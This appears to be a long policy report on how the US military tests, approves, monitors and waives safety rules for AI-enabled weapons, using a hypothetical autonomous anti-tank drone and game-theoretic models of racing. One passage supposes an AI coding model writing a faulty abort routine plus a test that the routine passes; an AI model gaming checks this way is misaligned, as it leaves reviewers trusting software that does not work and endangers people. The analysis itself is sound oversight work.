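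Even a small survey can disprove a general claim, such as that the Pentagon's AI requirements always reflect the tenets. One truthful "no" would be enough, and GAO received four. The survey can also reveal kinds of failure that nobody had listed, such as tools missing from classified networks. It can't rank the services or show a trend. It also can't show whether any of the ten systems is safe, because GAO asked officials what they had done and did not test the systems.

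The components answered between 12 June and 14 August 2025, when the working council was still dormant or had only just resumed. Although GAO updated its project summaries to March 2026, the answers predate the January 2026 strategy and mostly describe practice under the older, more cautious policy. It would be wrong to blame the strategy for them, and a repeat survey would be needed to learn whether practice has since become worse.

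GAO recommended that the CDAO give the working council a charter defining its members' duties and how often it meets, and that the CDAO address the staffing needs of the Responsible AI Division. The Pentagon agreed to both by email. KJZZ reported that it had done neither by 22 October, though eight days is too short a time to judge. ExecutiveGov mentions that components interpret the same guidance differently, and a charter would help with that. However, the Pentagon could carry out both recommendations without making any tenet mandatory. GAO may not have asked for more because it largely accepted the department's argument that responsible AI speeds adoption, and judged the CDAO against that goal.

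### What Congress has ordered

GAO also asked Congress to consider requiring the Pentagon to carry out two older recommendations, both still open in May 2026. The first is to define which organisations are responsible for which parts of the department's collaboration on AI. The second is to assign responsibility for identifying its AI workforce and set a timetable for doing so. GAO's earlier audit of that workforce cited a national commission's 2021 conclusion that the shortage of AI talent was among the greatest obstacles to the country being ready for AI by 2025. The Pentagon has acted on some similar advice. After GAO's 2022 audit of the department's AI strategy, the CDAO set up a yearly check on whether the strategy needs revising, and GAO accepted this as meeting its recommendation.

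Democratic senators Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons wrote on 21 September 2026 that agencies had put adopting AI ahead of "effective governance". Military Times quotes Reed as saying that Congress itself must provide "standards, and rules of the road". Congress usually does so through the annual defence authorisation act, such as the one for fiscal 2027.

The act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, had already gone some way. Section 1533 ordered the Pentagon to form a cross-functional team, led by the CDAO, to assess AI models and oversee their use. The act set three deadlines:

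- by 1 June 2026, form the team
- by 1 June 2027, produce a department-wide framework for assessing models, with standards for performance, testing, security and ethical use
- by 1 January 2028, assess the major AI systems against it

The same act required the Pentagon to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026, under the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee's job is to study AI more advanced than any now in use, including artificial general intelligence, and how the department should evaluate, adopt and govern it. It must report to Congress by 31 January 2027.

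Both starting dates have passed. The leadership page that Vincent describes does not help establish whether the Pentagon started the assessment team on time, because it would not show who leads the team or whether it has a leader.

Section 1533 comes closer than anything before it to a general safety standard for the Pentagon's AI, because it requires the Pentagon to set common criteria and assess each major system against them. But Congress gave the work to an office that had filled three of its ten responsible AI posts, and the first full round of assessments may come two years after the act, by which time suppliers may have replaced the models several times.

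The statute is more secure than the tenets because the Barrier Removal Board can't waive it. The Pentagon therefore still has to produce a framework and carry out the assessments. But the board could probably waive any rules the team adds to the framework, such as a requirement that a targeting model pass a red-team attack before use, because those rules would be the department's own.

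## How is an AI-enabled weapon tested and approved in the United States?

Suppose the US Army wants a small drone that can destroy enemy armoured vehicles even after jamming has cut its radio link. A crew marks an area on a map and launches the drone, which searches there with a camera. When its neural network recognises an armoured vehicle, the drone dives and explodes. No single office licenses such a weapon. The programme manager has to rate its hazards under MIL-STD-882E, obtain any approvals that Directive 3000.09 requires, and put it through tests, and much of this work overlaps.

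The Army starts by writing a requirement, which should include a limit on wrong attacks, such as one per 1,000 flights. It would have to choose that figure itself, because the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current text of Directive 3000.09, contains no threshold. The directive only requires the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability for autonomy.

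### Rating the drone's hazards

Under MIL-STD-882E, engineers list everything about the drone that could cause a mishap and rate each hazard by severity and probability. A catastrophic mishap could kill or totally disable someone, or cost at least $10 million. A critical one could leave someone partly disabled for life or put three people in hospital. A marginal one could make someone miss a day's work, and a negligible one would do less than that. Probability is judged over the life of the item, and the 2012 edition gives example figures for each level. The table shows the standard's ratings, with five of the drone's hazards placed where its engineers might put them.

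| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (1 in 10 or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (1 in 100 to 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious: propeller cuts a soldier's hand at launch | Medium |
| Occasional (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100) | High: drone attacks a bus | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (1 in a million to 1 in 1,000) | Serious: drone strays and hits friendly troops | Medium: battery fire puts three soldiers in hospital | Medium | Low |
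| Improbable (under 1 in a million) | Medium: warhead explodes in storage | Medium | Medium | Low |

The rating determines who may accept the risk. By long-standing Pentagon practice, the service's acquisition executive decides on high risks, the executive in charge of a group of programmes decides on serious ones, and the programme manager decides on anything lower. A representative of the users must also agree to accept a high or serious risk. The Army is now reorganising the middle level. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, Army guidance of 1 October 2026 creates a single acquisition executive for autonomy, who would presumably decide whether to accept the drone's serious risks.

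If trials suggest that the drone attacks the wrong kind of vehicle, such as a bus, once in 200 flights, the hazard is occasional and the risk high. Each drone flies only once, so this is also the probability over its lifetime, and an Army that launched 10,000 drones could expect about 50 wrong attacks. To classify the hazard as remote, engineers would need roughly 3,000 independent trials without a wrong attack, by the rule of three. Even then the risk would be serious, and it could not fall below medium unless they eliminated the hazard.

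The remote level is also wide, covering failure rates from just over one in a million to just under one in 1,000. Those 10,000 drones would probably make no wrong attacks at the lowest rate and nearly ten at the highest. Drones at either end of the range would get the same rating, so the official who accepts the risk should also ask for the expected number of wrong attacks.

MIL-STD-882E also ranks the ways to reduce a risk. Engineers should eliminate the hazard by design if they can, then reduce it by changing the design, then add safety devices, then warnings, and rely on training and procedures last. The hazard can't be designed out here, because a warhead too weak to destroy a bus would also be too weak to destroy a tank. Telling crews to avoid roads with civilian traffic is easy, but it is a procedure, which is the weakest kind of measure.

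### Software control and learned behaviour

Engineers can estimate how often a switch fails from records of similar switches. Under the standard, they aren't expected to do this for software, because it is usually specific to one system. The standard instead uses a control category, which reflects how much power the software has over the hazard. The category and the severity together determine a criticality level from 1 to 5.

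| Software control category | Example in the drone | Level if the mishap could kill |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous: nothing can intervene in time | The network picks a vehicle after losing its radio link | 1 |
| Semi-autonomous: an independent safeguard has time to intervene | The same network while an operator can still abort | 1 |
| Redundant fault-tolerant: something else must complete the command, with independent back-ups | Software requests arming, but separate launch sensors must agree | 2 |
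| Influential: informs people's decisions, but nobody has to act on it to avoid a mishap | Battery estimate on the crew's tablet | 3 |
| No safety impact | Software that counts drones in stock | 5 |

At level 1 the team must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and test in depth for safety. At level 2 it can skip analysing the code, and at level 3 it can also skip the design. Level 4 requires only safety-specific testing, and level 5 requires none. An abort button doesn't reduce the work on the drone's network, because the level is 1 with or without it.

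Code analysis is the part of the process that suits learned software least. An engineer could read every line of the network's code and still not know whether the drone will mistake a bus for a troop carrier, because that depends on millions of numbers set during training.

If a team leaves level 1 work undone, the standard requires it to record the software's contribution to risk as high. The programme manager must then either pay for the missing work or ask for formal acceptance of a high risk. With a neural network, paying may not be an option, because nobody knows how to do the missing analysis. Under a strict reading of the standard, the drone's network would go to the acquisition executive as a high risk, however well it had done in trials. But a team could also read the standard loosely and report the analysis complete because somebody had read the code. The loose reading is cheaper,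 and I suspect few programme managers would choose the strict one.

A runtime limit that blocked every dive outside the marked area would be simple enough for the full level 1 analysis, but it would not protect a bus inside the area.

### Does the drone need senior approval?

Directive 3000.09 requires extra approvals for some autonomous weapons, and whether the drone needs them depends on who selects its targets. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The drone is still semi-autonomous if the operator chooses a particular formation of tanks and lets it decide which one to hit. It becomes an autonomous weapon, even with the same hardware and software, if the operator orders it to attack any tank in a valley, because a type of vehicle is not a specific group.

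The boundary is harder to find when targets move. Tan describes a brigade that sends drones against a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive, and the directive doesn't settle whether searching for them one by one still counts as attacking the group the operator chose.

The Department of Defense added a flow chart to the directive in 2023 to help programme managers decide. It asks four questions about a proposed weapon, and a yes to any of them sends the weapon down the ordinary acquisition path without senior review:

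- Does an earlier senior approval cover it, or is it intended only for semi-autonomous use?
- Is it an operator-supervised weapon that attacks equipment, defending crewed platforms or installations against sudden or mass attacks?
- Is it a similar weapon defending remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles or vessels?
- Does it use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment?

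The drone qualifies for none of the four exemptions, because it is new, has an autonomous mode, attacks rather than defends, and carries explosives. Adding a semi-autonomous mode wouldn't make it exempt, since the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons covers only those with no autonomous mode. The service must document any decision that a weapon is exempt, and exempt weapons must still go through the testing the directive requires.

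There is a sensible case for exempting defensive weapons, because crews have little time to stop an incoming missile and armed forces have long experience with automated defences. But the exemption would seem to cover a Patriot battery firing automatically at missiles under its crew's supervision, and that experience includes the Patriot shootdowns of 2003.

### Two reviews and a waiver

Two of the three officials who review the drone before formal development also review it before fielding. For a smaller programme, formal development starts after the preliminary design review, when engineers have a basic design but haven't yet committed to its details.

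| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | Under secretaries for policy and for research; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs |
| Human judgement | The design allows for it | Tests of the interface, doctrine and training have demonstrated it |
| Failures | The design addresses and minimises them | Safeguards work, and someone is monitoring for changed conditions |
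| Testing | Plans exist | Tests have assessed performance in realistic conditions |
| Correcting errors | No separate check | Tests have shown that engineers can reprogram the system quickly |
| Law | Preliminary legal review | Completed legal review |

All of the listed officials must approve the drone, so any one of them can stop it, just as any of three offices can stop a submarine's certification. But none of the listed officials runs an independent safety or testing office. The operational test director belongs to a working group that supports the reviewers, but does not sign the approval. The group's other members also come from inside the government, so the drone might reach the Secretary's senior officials without any outside engineer having examined it.

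The directive gives reviewers no numerical pass mark. It requires tests to be adequate for the possible consequences of an unintended engagement, and the officials decide what is adequate. If the policy under secretary accepted a failure rate of one in 1,000 and the vice chairman wanted one in 10,000, the directive would not settle the disagreement, though the vice chairman could refuse to sign.

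Fielding means any operational use, including use of a prototype, so the Army could not avoid the second review by sending 50 "experimental" drones to a war. However, any of the reviewing officials may request the waiver of the senior reviews for urgent military need. That waiver does not cover the directive's testing requirements, although the Barrier Removal Board could waive those too. The directive sets no expiry date for a waiver. Outsiders would probably not hear of a waiver, since DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) found the department largely unforthcoming about how it applies the directive to specific weapons.

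### The directive does not require a human in the loop

Directive 3000.09 requires designers to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not always require a human in the loop (a person who must approve each attack), although many people believe it does. Under its definition, an autonomous weapon does not need anyone to approve the individual target.

For the drone, an officer might exercise all of the appropriate judgement before launch. The officer could study the area, confirm that civilians have left it, limit the search to 30 minutes and accept the risk of a mistake. A different officer might launch the same drone over a busy road after a glance at the map. The directive's phrase gives no rule for telling these cases apart. According to Tan, the United States has said it left the term vague on purpose because the right level of judgement varies with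 the situation. That is reasonable for a commander, but a tester needs someone to turn the term into conditions that a trial can check.

The directive does limit what a weapon can do after launch. If the weapon can't complete an engagement within the time and area the commander intended, it must stop or ask an operator for more input. The drone can't ask while its radio is jammed, so it must stop.

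Part of the confusion comes from how officials describe current practice. In *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, a Pentagon official says that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. That may be true of the weapons now in use, but the directive doesn't require either.

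The same report covers a revision of the joint doctrine on targeting, which was approved in April 2026 but not released to the public. The revised doctrine describes an expected move from systems in which a human starts an action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and states that the speed of war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not provide them.

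This doctrine cannot approve the drone. Directive 3000.09 requires the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs to publish doctrine consistent with it, and the senior reviews would still apply. Doctrine could still affect the outcome, because reviewers must judge whether troops' use of a weapon will allow enough human judgement. If monitoring is normal under the doctrine, reviewers may find it easier to accept a drone when no person has chosen which vehicle it will hit.

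### The overdue revision

The White House memorandum NSPM-11 of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a yearly review. By early December no public report of a new version had appeared. The January 2023 text therefore still seems to be in force, although the Pentagon could have issued a revision that drew no attention.

Within a week of the order, Senator Ruben Gallego objected to the haste and asked Hegseth what would reduce the risks if a revision sped up fielding, compressed testing or curtailed human judgement (Gallego, 2026). NSPM-11 doesn't order compressed testing or less human judgement, and one of its definitions could make testing stricter. Directive 3000.09 requires tests to confirm that AI is robust "according to design requirements". NSPM-11 defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, "including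 outside intended operating conditions". If the Army designed the drone for deserts, the drone could pass the directive's test without being tried in snow, but NSPM-11's definition would give testers a reason to try it there too.

Outside proposals for the revision differ mainly over what should count as the weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the directive's readers focus too much on drones and missiles and too little on the software that directs them. It proposes extending the definition to any agent, in a munition or in command software, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Tan, writing for Just Security, would keep the existing definitions, explain how tightly an operator must define a target group, and state where AI agents that plan and carry out military actions belong.

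The difference would matter if the Army bought 200 drones and a program that assigned each one a target. Under the current text, the Army might argue that only the drones were weapons and the program was command software. CSIS would have the senior officials review the program because it makes the more important decision. Tan's version would help more with the single drone and the scattered tanks, and the Pentagon could adopt it with a few worked examples.

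CSIS's word "capable" would also extend senior review to more weapons, because the directive now exempts those *intended* only for semi-autonomous use. Tan gives the example of Anduril's Altius drones, which can apparently carry out a whole mission alone, though the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision to attack. The Army could treat such a drone as semi-autonomous today, but a test based on capability would require senior review before anyone set it to attack without an operator's decision.

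Extending the directive to targeting software would lengthen the queue for review. CSIS also suggests covering any military agent whose actions can lead to death or destruction, which is much broader than its formal definition and might include a program that ranks intelligence reports. Three busy officials can't examine every such program carefully, so the formal definition seems better. The Pentagon could extend the directive to targeting software and clarify target groups at the same time. CSIS still wants the military to start experimenting with autonomy now, and argues that Russia learns from each engagement while the United States deliberates.

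Congress may write the directive's review process into law. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2027 that would do this. The draft would also require weapons to allow human supervision, provide a way to intervene or end an attack, and keep records of how they selected targets. A drone that keeps hunting for targets after losing its radio link would have trouble meeting the first two conditions, so the draft would restrict it more than the directive does. The committee nonetheless urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. On 17 November, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reported that Congress still had to negotiate and pass the final act.

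### Developmental and operational tests

In developmental testing, engineers find out whether the drone meets its specification and under what conditions it fails. They might run the network on stored images, put the flight computer in a simulator, and then fly unarmed drones against real and inflatable tanks while a team jams the radio. Directive 3000.09 also requires repeated cyber-security tests and an analysis of unexpected emergent behaviour. For example, the drone might learn to identify tanks by the tracks they leave in sand, and then attack a tractor that leaves similar tracks.

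In operational testing, soldiers choose the search areas, work when tired, and decide whether the weather is good enough. A cheap drone might be neither a major programme nor under the operational test director's oversight. The Army would then plan its own tests, but the directive's requirements would be the same.

In December 2025, GAO compared the Pentagon's testing policies with four practices of leading product developers: involving testers early, testing repeatedly as the design changes, using digital models that match the real product, and continually asking users for feedback. GAO found that the policies were not fully consistent with these practices, according to the Military.com report *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities*. The Pentagon agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations and partly agreed with five. The Navy rejected the remaining one, which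 called for test plans to include agreements on how to get continuing feedback from users.

GAO was mainly concerned with delay. The Pentagon expected its major programmes to take about 12 years to deliver a first capability, up from 10 in 2019. But the same practices would probably also make the drone safer. A tester who joins before the design is fixed can ask for a camera log that investigators could use to explain a mistaken attack. Adding one later may mean rebuilding the drone. Testers also need the manufacturer's data. On the Air Force's T-7A training jet, officials struggled to get data in time, and cyber-security rules made large files hard to transfer. This problem would be worse with a neural network, because testers need its training images to know which conditions it wasn't trained on.

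Responsibility for testing is also changing. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth created Project Agincourt, which is meant to lead to a separate command for autonomous warfare by October 2027. National Law Review expects the Pentagon's manager for unmanned systems to handle both technology development and developmental testing, and a joint task force to handle operational testing, training and deployment. Combining these jobs would shorten the time between a failed test and a repair. But it would also make the people who want to deploy a drone responsible for judging whether it is ready, a conflict of interest that Congress tried to avoid when it created the operational test director.

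### Changing the software

Once the drone is in service, the enemy will start to hide from it. Suppose tank crews hang netting over their vehicles, the drone stops recognising them, and the Army retrains the network on new images over a weekend. Directive 3000.09 encourages this, since before a weapon is fielded, reviewers must see evidence that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. It also requires engineers to test changes for damage to critical safety features, with automated tools wherever feasible.

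The drone's operating states, as the directive calls them, partly determine how much more testing the update needs. The drone might have six: stored, launched, searching, tracking, diving and aborting. A state transition matrix records which states can follow each one. If an update let the drone go from searching to diving without first tracking the vehicle, the matrix would change and the operational test director could require a new test of the whole system.

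Retraining the network leaves all six states and the matrix unchanged, but the new network may have learned from the netting to classify anything with a blurred outline as a tank, including a bus under a tree. A rule based on changed states suits conventional software but can miss the most dangerous kind of change in a learned system. Every change must still be tested, but the tests could be brief. A new senior review is necessary only if the algorithms, mission, environment, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those already approved, and the directive gives no measure of "substantially". It would be safer to require new test flights against both tanks and buses whenever the network's weights change.

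AI may also write some of the drone's conventional software. According to *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026), the Pentagon's September 2026 software instruction classes AI-written code as "unverified input" and requires a human to review and approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function. If an AI assistant rewrote the drone's abort routine, an engineer would have to review and approve the new code before anyone added it to the drone, and the developers would remain accountable for the result.

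The instruction also covers tests that an AI writes, according to MeriTalk. If a model gets the drone's abort conditions wrong, it could write a faulty routine and then a test that the routine passes. The main weakness is the human reviewer. Automation bias affects programmers as well as missile crews, and an engineer who has approved 400 sound changes may not read the next one closely. Teams must also record which models, versions and important datasets they used. If one model later turned out to write faulty abort routines, the Army could at least find every weapon that contained its work.

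These code reviews would not catch the mistake about the netting, because the error is in the network's learned numbers, not in code that an AI assistant wrote. Another part of the instruction would help more, because it directs each component to assess the risks of every AI-enabled capability, check its performance before deployment, and keep monitoring it in operation.

### Monitoring the drone in service

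Directive 3000.09 requires a monitoring regime before a weapon is fielded, to detect changes in the environment, the data or the way troops use the weapon. The drone must therefore be monitored, whereas the Pentagon's responsible AI tenets only encourage monitoring. KJZZ reported that the three officials did not know whether anyone would monitor their projects, probably because they had not yet paid for it. If any of those projects is an autonomous weapon, its team will have to pay for monitoring before fielding.

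The drone is especially hard to monitor because, unlike a radar, it destroys its log along with itself. The log is lost unless the drone sends back its last images, and the Army wants the drone for places where jamming blocks transmission. According to the Arms Control Association, the Senate's draft act would create a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. A near miss by this drone would be a dive that it broke off at the last moment, and anyone would learn of it only if the drone survived the flight. The Army could fit some drones with recorders that withstand the blast, or send a second drone to watch a sample of attacks. Without such measures, the Army may have to rely on people on the ground to learn about the bus.

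## Do military pressures favour safety or speed?

If an army tests its anti-tank drone for another year, an enemy may field one first. One view is that such rivalry leads armed forces to cut testing. The other is that commanders will insist on testing, even if nobody requires it, because they want weapons they can rely on.

### The argument from rivalry

The argument that rivalry erodes safety has four premises and a conclusion:

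1. Each of two rival states wants to field an AI capability before the other.
2. Testing takes time, so a state that tests less can field sooner.
3. Each state expects to lose more by coming second than by having the accidents that extra testing would prevent.
4. Neither state can make the other keep testing.
5. Therefore each state cuts its testing, although both would be better off if neither did.

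Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, raised a similar concern for a different reason in *Technology Roulette* (2018), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Military superiority is usually justified as a deterrent, and Danzig pointed out that deterrence reduces attacks but not accidents. New technology also spreads quickly to countries that spend less on safety. He therefore expected the pursuit of superiority to increase the risk of losing control, even if the United States never skipped a test. He wanted the country to continue pursuing superiority, but also to design systems that recover well from failure and help its opponents avoid accidents.

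Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) expressed the argument from rivalry as a mathematical model in *Racing to the Precipice*. They meant it to describe teams racing to build the first very powerful AI, but thought it could fit other races in which finishing first brings a large advantage.

In the model, each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its system works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins and its system works, 1 − e if a rival wins and the rival's system works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. Here e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The larger µ is, the more the race depends on capability rather than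 on who takes fewer precautions.

Suppose two states both choose safety level s, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. If one of them lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so it gains εse/µ. But it would have won half the time anyway, and those wins now carry an extra risk of ε, which costs it ε/2. The gain and the cost balance when

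s = µ/(2e)

or at s = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. At this level, a Nash equilibrium, neither state can do better by changing its safety alone. With n teams, n replaces the 2.

Suppose states A and B are racing to field an AI system that directs missile defences. Both begin with full precautions, a safety level of 1. If A cut its level to 0.9, its chance of winning would become 1 − (µ − 0.1)²/(2µ²).

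| Conditions | A's payoff with no cut | A's chance of winning after the cut | A's payoff after the cut | Safety level in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner-cutting matters, total enmity (µ = 1, e = 1) | 0.50 | 59.5% | 0.54 | 0.5 |
| Skill matters more, total enmity (µ = 4, e = 1) | 0.50 | 52.5% | 0.47 | 1 |
| Corner-cutting matters, milder enmity (µ = 1, e = 0.5) | 0.75 | 59.5% | 0.74 | 1 |

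A benefits from cutting safety only under the conditions in the top row. B then has the same reason to cut, and both continue until their safety levels reach 0.5. Each state still wins half the time, but half of all races end in disaster, so each state's payoff falls from 0.50 to 0.25. When skill matters more, the cut barely improves A's odds of winning and isn't worth the risk. When enmity is milder, A can tolerate losing because it still gets 0.5 when B succeeds.

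Adding competitors makes the race more dangerous. With µ = 4 and e = 1, two states take full precautions, but five would settle at a precaution level of 0.8, which means a one in five chance of disaster. Information can also add risk. With two states, µ = 2 and e = 1, there is no risk if neither state knows anyone's capability. The risk is 33 per cent if each state knows its own capability, and 42 per cent if each also knows the other's. A state that knows it is behind, or only just ahead, has a reason to take fewer precautions. Armed forces spend a lot of money finding out how capable their rivals are, and this result suggests that doing so could make a disaster more likely.

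The model helps identify the conditions that make a race dangerous, but it can't predict how armed forces will behave, because nobody has measured µ or e for a real military competition. It also assumes that there is one winner and that a disaster hurts everyone equally. But armed forces usually field AI one system at a time, and a crash often does the most harm to the force that skipped the tests, which would weaken the incentive to skip them.

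### What rushed programmes show

Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, argued that states were not in an AI arms race in the strict sense, which requires abnormally fast growth in military spending. One estimate put American defence research on AI at $5 billion in 2020, about 0.7 per cent of the Pentagon's budget. But he thought the belief in a race could alone lead states to field systems before fully testing them.

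His best evidence of rushed testing is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that tilts its rotors to take off like a helicopter. Under schedule pressure, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of vortex ring state, in which a rotor sinks into its own disturbed air and loses lift. That state caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 people. The case shows that a military programme will cut important tests, but it is poor evidence about rivalry, because the programme manager blamed a funding deadline. A slow bureaucracy can also rush safety work. The Pentagon put the F-35 fighter into production before its first test flight, even though the aircraft took 25 years to get from conception to operational deployment.

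The Air Force's hurried early missile programmes fit the argument from rivalry better, because they were part of the competition with the Soviet Union. But the US Navy adopted its strict submarine certification during the same competition, and Scharre notes that Soviet and Russian submarines have had a much higher accident rate than American ones. Rivalry seems to put pressure on safety without determining how a force responds.

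Once systems are in service, a different pressure arises. If one side's machines decide faster than the other side's people can, the slower side may hand over more decisions to machines just to keep up. Scharre compares this with automated share trading, which has caused sudden price crashes. Regulators responded by requiring exchanges to halt trading when prices move too fast, but no regulator can order two armies to pause.

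### The argument from reliability

The opposing argument also starts from self-interest:

1. A commander can plan around a weapon only if its behaviour is predictable.
2. Troops avoid weapons they don't trust, and weapons that fail in combat help the enemy.
3. Testing finds many failures before combat does.
4. Therefore a force that wants to win will test its weapons, whatever its rivals do.

Scharre also takes seriously the argument that military pressures favour safety. Armed forces want effective control over their own units, and equipment built to military specifications is often more robust than its commercial equivalent, even when that makes it bulkier or harder to use. CNA (2019), a research organisation that works for the US Navy, gave "appropriate trust" as one strategic reason to work on AI safety, because troops may otherwise rely on AI too much or refuse to use it. The Council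 on Foreign Relations' *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* says that Pentagon staff use human oversight and accountability to guard against catastrophic risks, and rejects the idea that these safeguards are obstacles.

The weakest premise is that troops avoid systems they don't trust. It assumes that users can refuse a system and that their trust matches its actual reliability. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, reports that officers can approve AI systems they don't trust. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes "trust gaps", periods when a technology works better than people believe, and warns of overconfidence. A commander would notice that a drone crashes on every third flight, but would probably not discover that it attacks the wrong vehicle once in a thousand flights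 until it had done so.

Armed forces also get little feedback in peacetime. A company whose product fails loses customers within months, but an army may own a weapon for ten years before an enemy tries to defeat it. Armed forces tolerate a good deal of risk as well. Scharre reports that accidents killed more than 5,000 American service members between 2006 and 2020, nearly a third of all deaths in the forces. That count covers accidents of every kind, so it is weak evidence about new technology, but it suggests that accidents alone seldom stop a programme.

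One model can combine the two arguments. Armstrong and colleagues assume that safety only slows a team down. Suppose instead that safety work makes up for half of that loss, because testers find faults that would also have lost battles. A state's score is then c − s/2, and the equilibrium becomes s = µ/e. Under the conditions in the top row of the table, where both states had chosen a safety level of 0.5, both now keep full precautions. If A cuts its safety level to 0.9, its chance of winning rises only to 54.9 per cent and its payoff falls to 0.49.

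The need for reliability encourages safety testing to the extent that the tests also help the force win. Testing a drone against jamming helps, since a jammed drone can't destroy tanks. Testing how often it attacks buses helps much less, because an army can kill many civilians this way and still win most of its battles. Military self-interest is therefore likely to produce more testing against enemy countermeasures than for harm to civilians, and a safety standard adds most where a failure does little harm to the force itself.

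### The January 2026 strategy

Hegseth's AI strategy of 9 January 2026 is a strong example of a defence ministry openly choosing speed. He described military AI as a race and concluded that "speed wins". He wrote that Department of War leaders had to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

Hegseth did not define "alignment". In AI research, the word means that a system behaves as people intend, so many readers will take the sentence as accepting AI that may not do what its users want. But in government, it often means agreement between offices or policies. The strategy uses "align" that way elsewhere, for example when Hegseth orders that AI policy guidance align with his directions. Jack Shanahan, the founding director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, did the same when he said in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon rolls out major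 reforms of R&D, AI* that he liked the "alignment rationale" of a related reorganisation. Hegseth may therefore have meant only that offices should act before they all agree. The surrounding passage, about learning speed and adoption rates, fits either reading.

Whether military pressures favour safety or speed depends on the case. Suppose drone attacks kill two soldiers a month at a base, and a new AI-guided gun would halve that. Another month of testing would then mean one more death on average. If the untested gun has a 1 per cent chance of shooting down a friendly helicopter with 12 people aboard, the expected loss is 0.12 lives, and the base should use the gun now. If the chance is 20 per cent, the expected loss is 2.4 lives, and the base should wait, provided that the tests would find the fault. Officials need some test results to know which case they are in. They can reasonably skip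 this calculation for low-stakes systems, such as a chatbot that fills in travel forms.

The department had real reasons to be impatient. Commercial models improve within months, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told GovCIO Media that the department had never used AI to its full potential. Officials also believed that China faced fewer constraints. Hegseth complained of "running a peacetime science fair while our adversaries are running a wartime arms race", according to Breaking Defense. Scharre had advised governments to avoid similar language because it encourages other states to take shortcuts as well.

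The preference for speed also predates Hegseth's tenure. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The New Iron Triangle* traces it to the Pentagon's 2023 AI adoption strategy and to Replicator, a programme to field autonomous systems quickly against China. The group argues that the Pentagon has chosen speed and capability over reliability.

### What the Barrier Removal Board may waive

The under secretary for research and engineering runs the monthly Barrier Removal Board. The board may waive "non-statutory requirements", those not set by an act of Congress, and escalate other obstacles for a quick decision. Hegseth called it a "barrier removal SWAT team" and said that the matters it escalates go to the deputy secretary, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. The same under secretary supervises the Pentagon's central AI office,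 so one official is responsible both for delivering AI quickly and for deciding which rules may delay it.

The strategy contains no list of rules the board can waive. The answers below are inferences from the source of each rule.

| Requirement | Source | Can the board waive it? |
|---|---|---|
| Operational testing before a major programme enters full production | Statute | No |
| A framework for assessing AI models by June 2027 | Statute | No |
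| Lawful targeting in war | Treaties and statutes | No |
| Security approval before software runs on a military network | Statute for the duty, policy for most of the procedure | In part |
| Testing of autonomous weapons under Directive 3000.09 | Pentagon policy | Apparently yes |
| Hazard analysis under MIL-STD-882E | Military standard | Yes, though the supplier's contract may need amending |

The board can't waive treaties or the Constitution, even though both are literally "non-statutory", because a government department can't release itself from either. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the defence act for fiscal 2026. Many speed up adoption, while others order the Pentagon to write standards and frameworks, and the board can't waive those orders because they are statutory.

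Hegseth's list of targets includes "test and evaluation and certification", but it is not entirely clear what he wanted to remove. He wrote of eliminating "blockers to" these activities, which could mean whatever slows testers down, such as a supplier that withholds data. A board that forced the supplier to release it would make weapons safer. But the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that Hegseth saw testing rules themselves as obstacles. The board has the power to act on either meaning.

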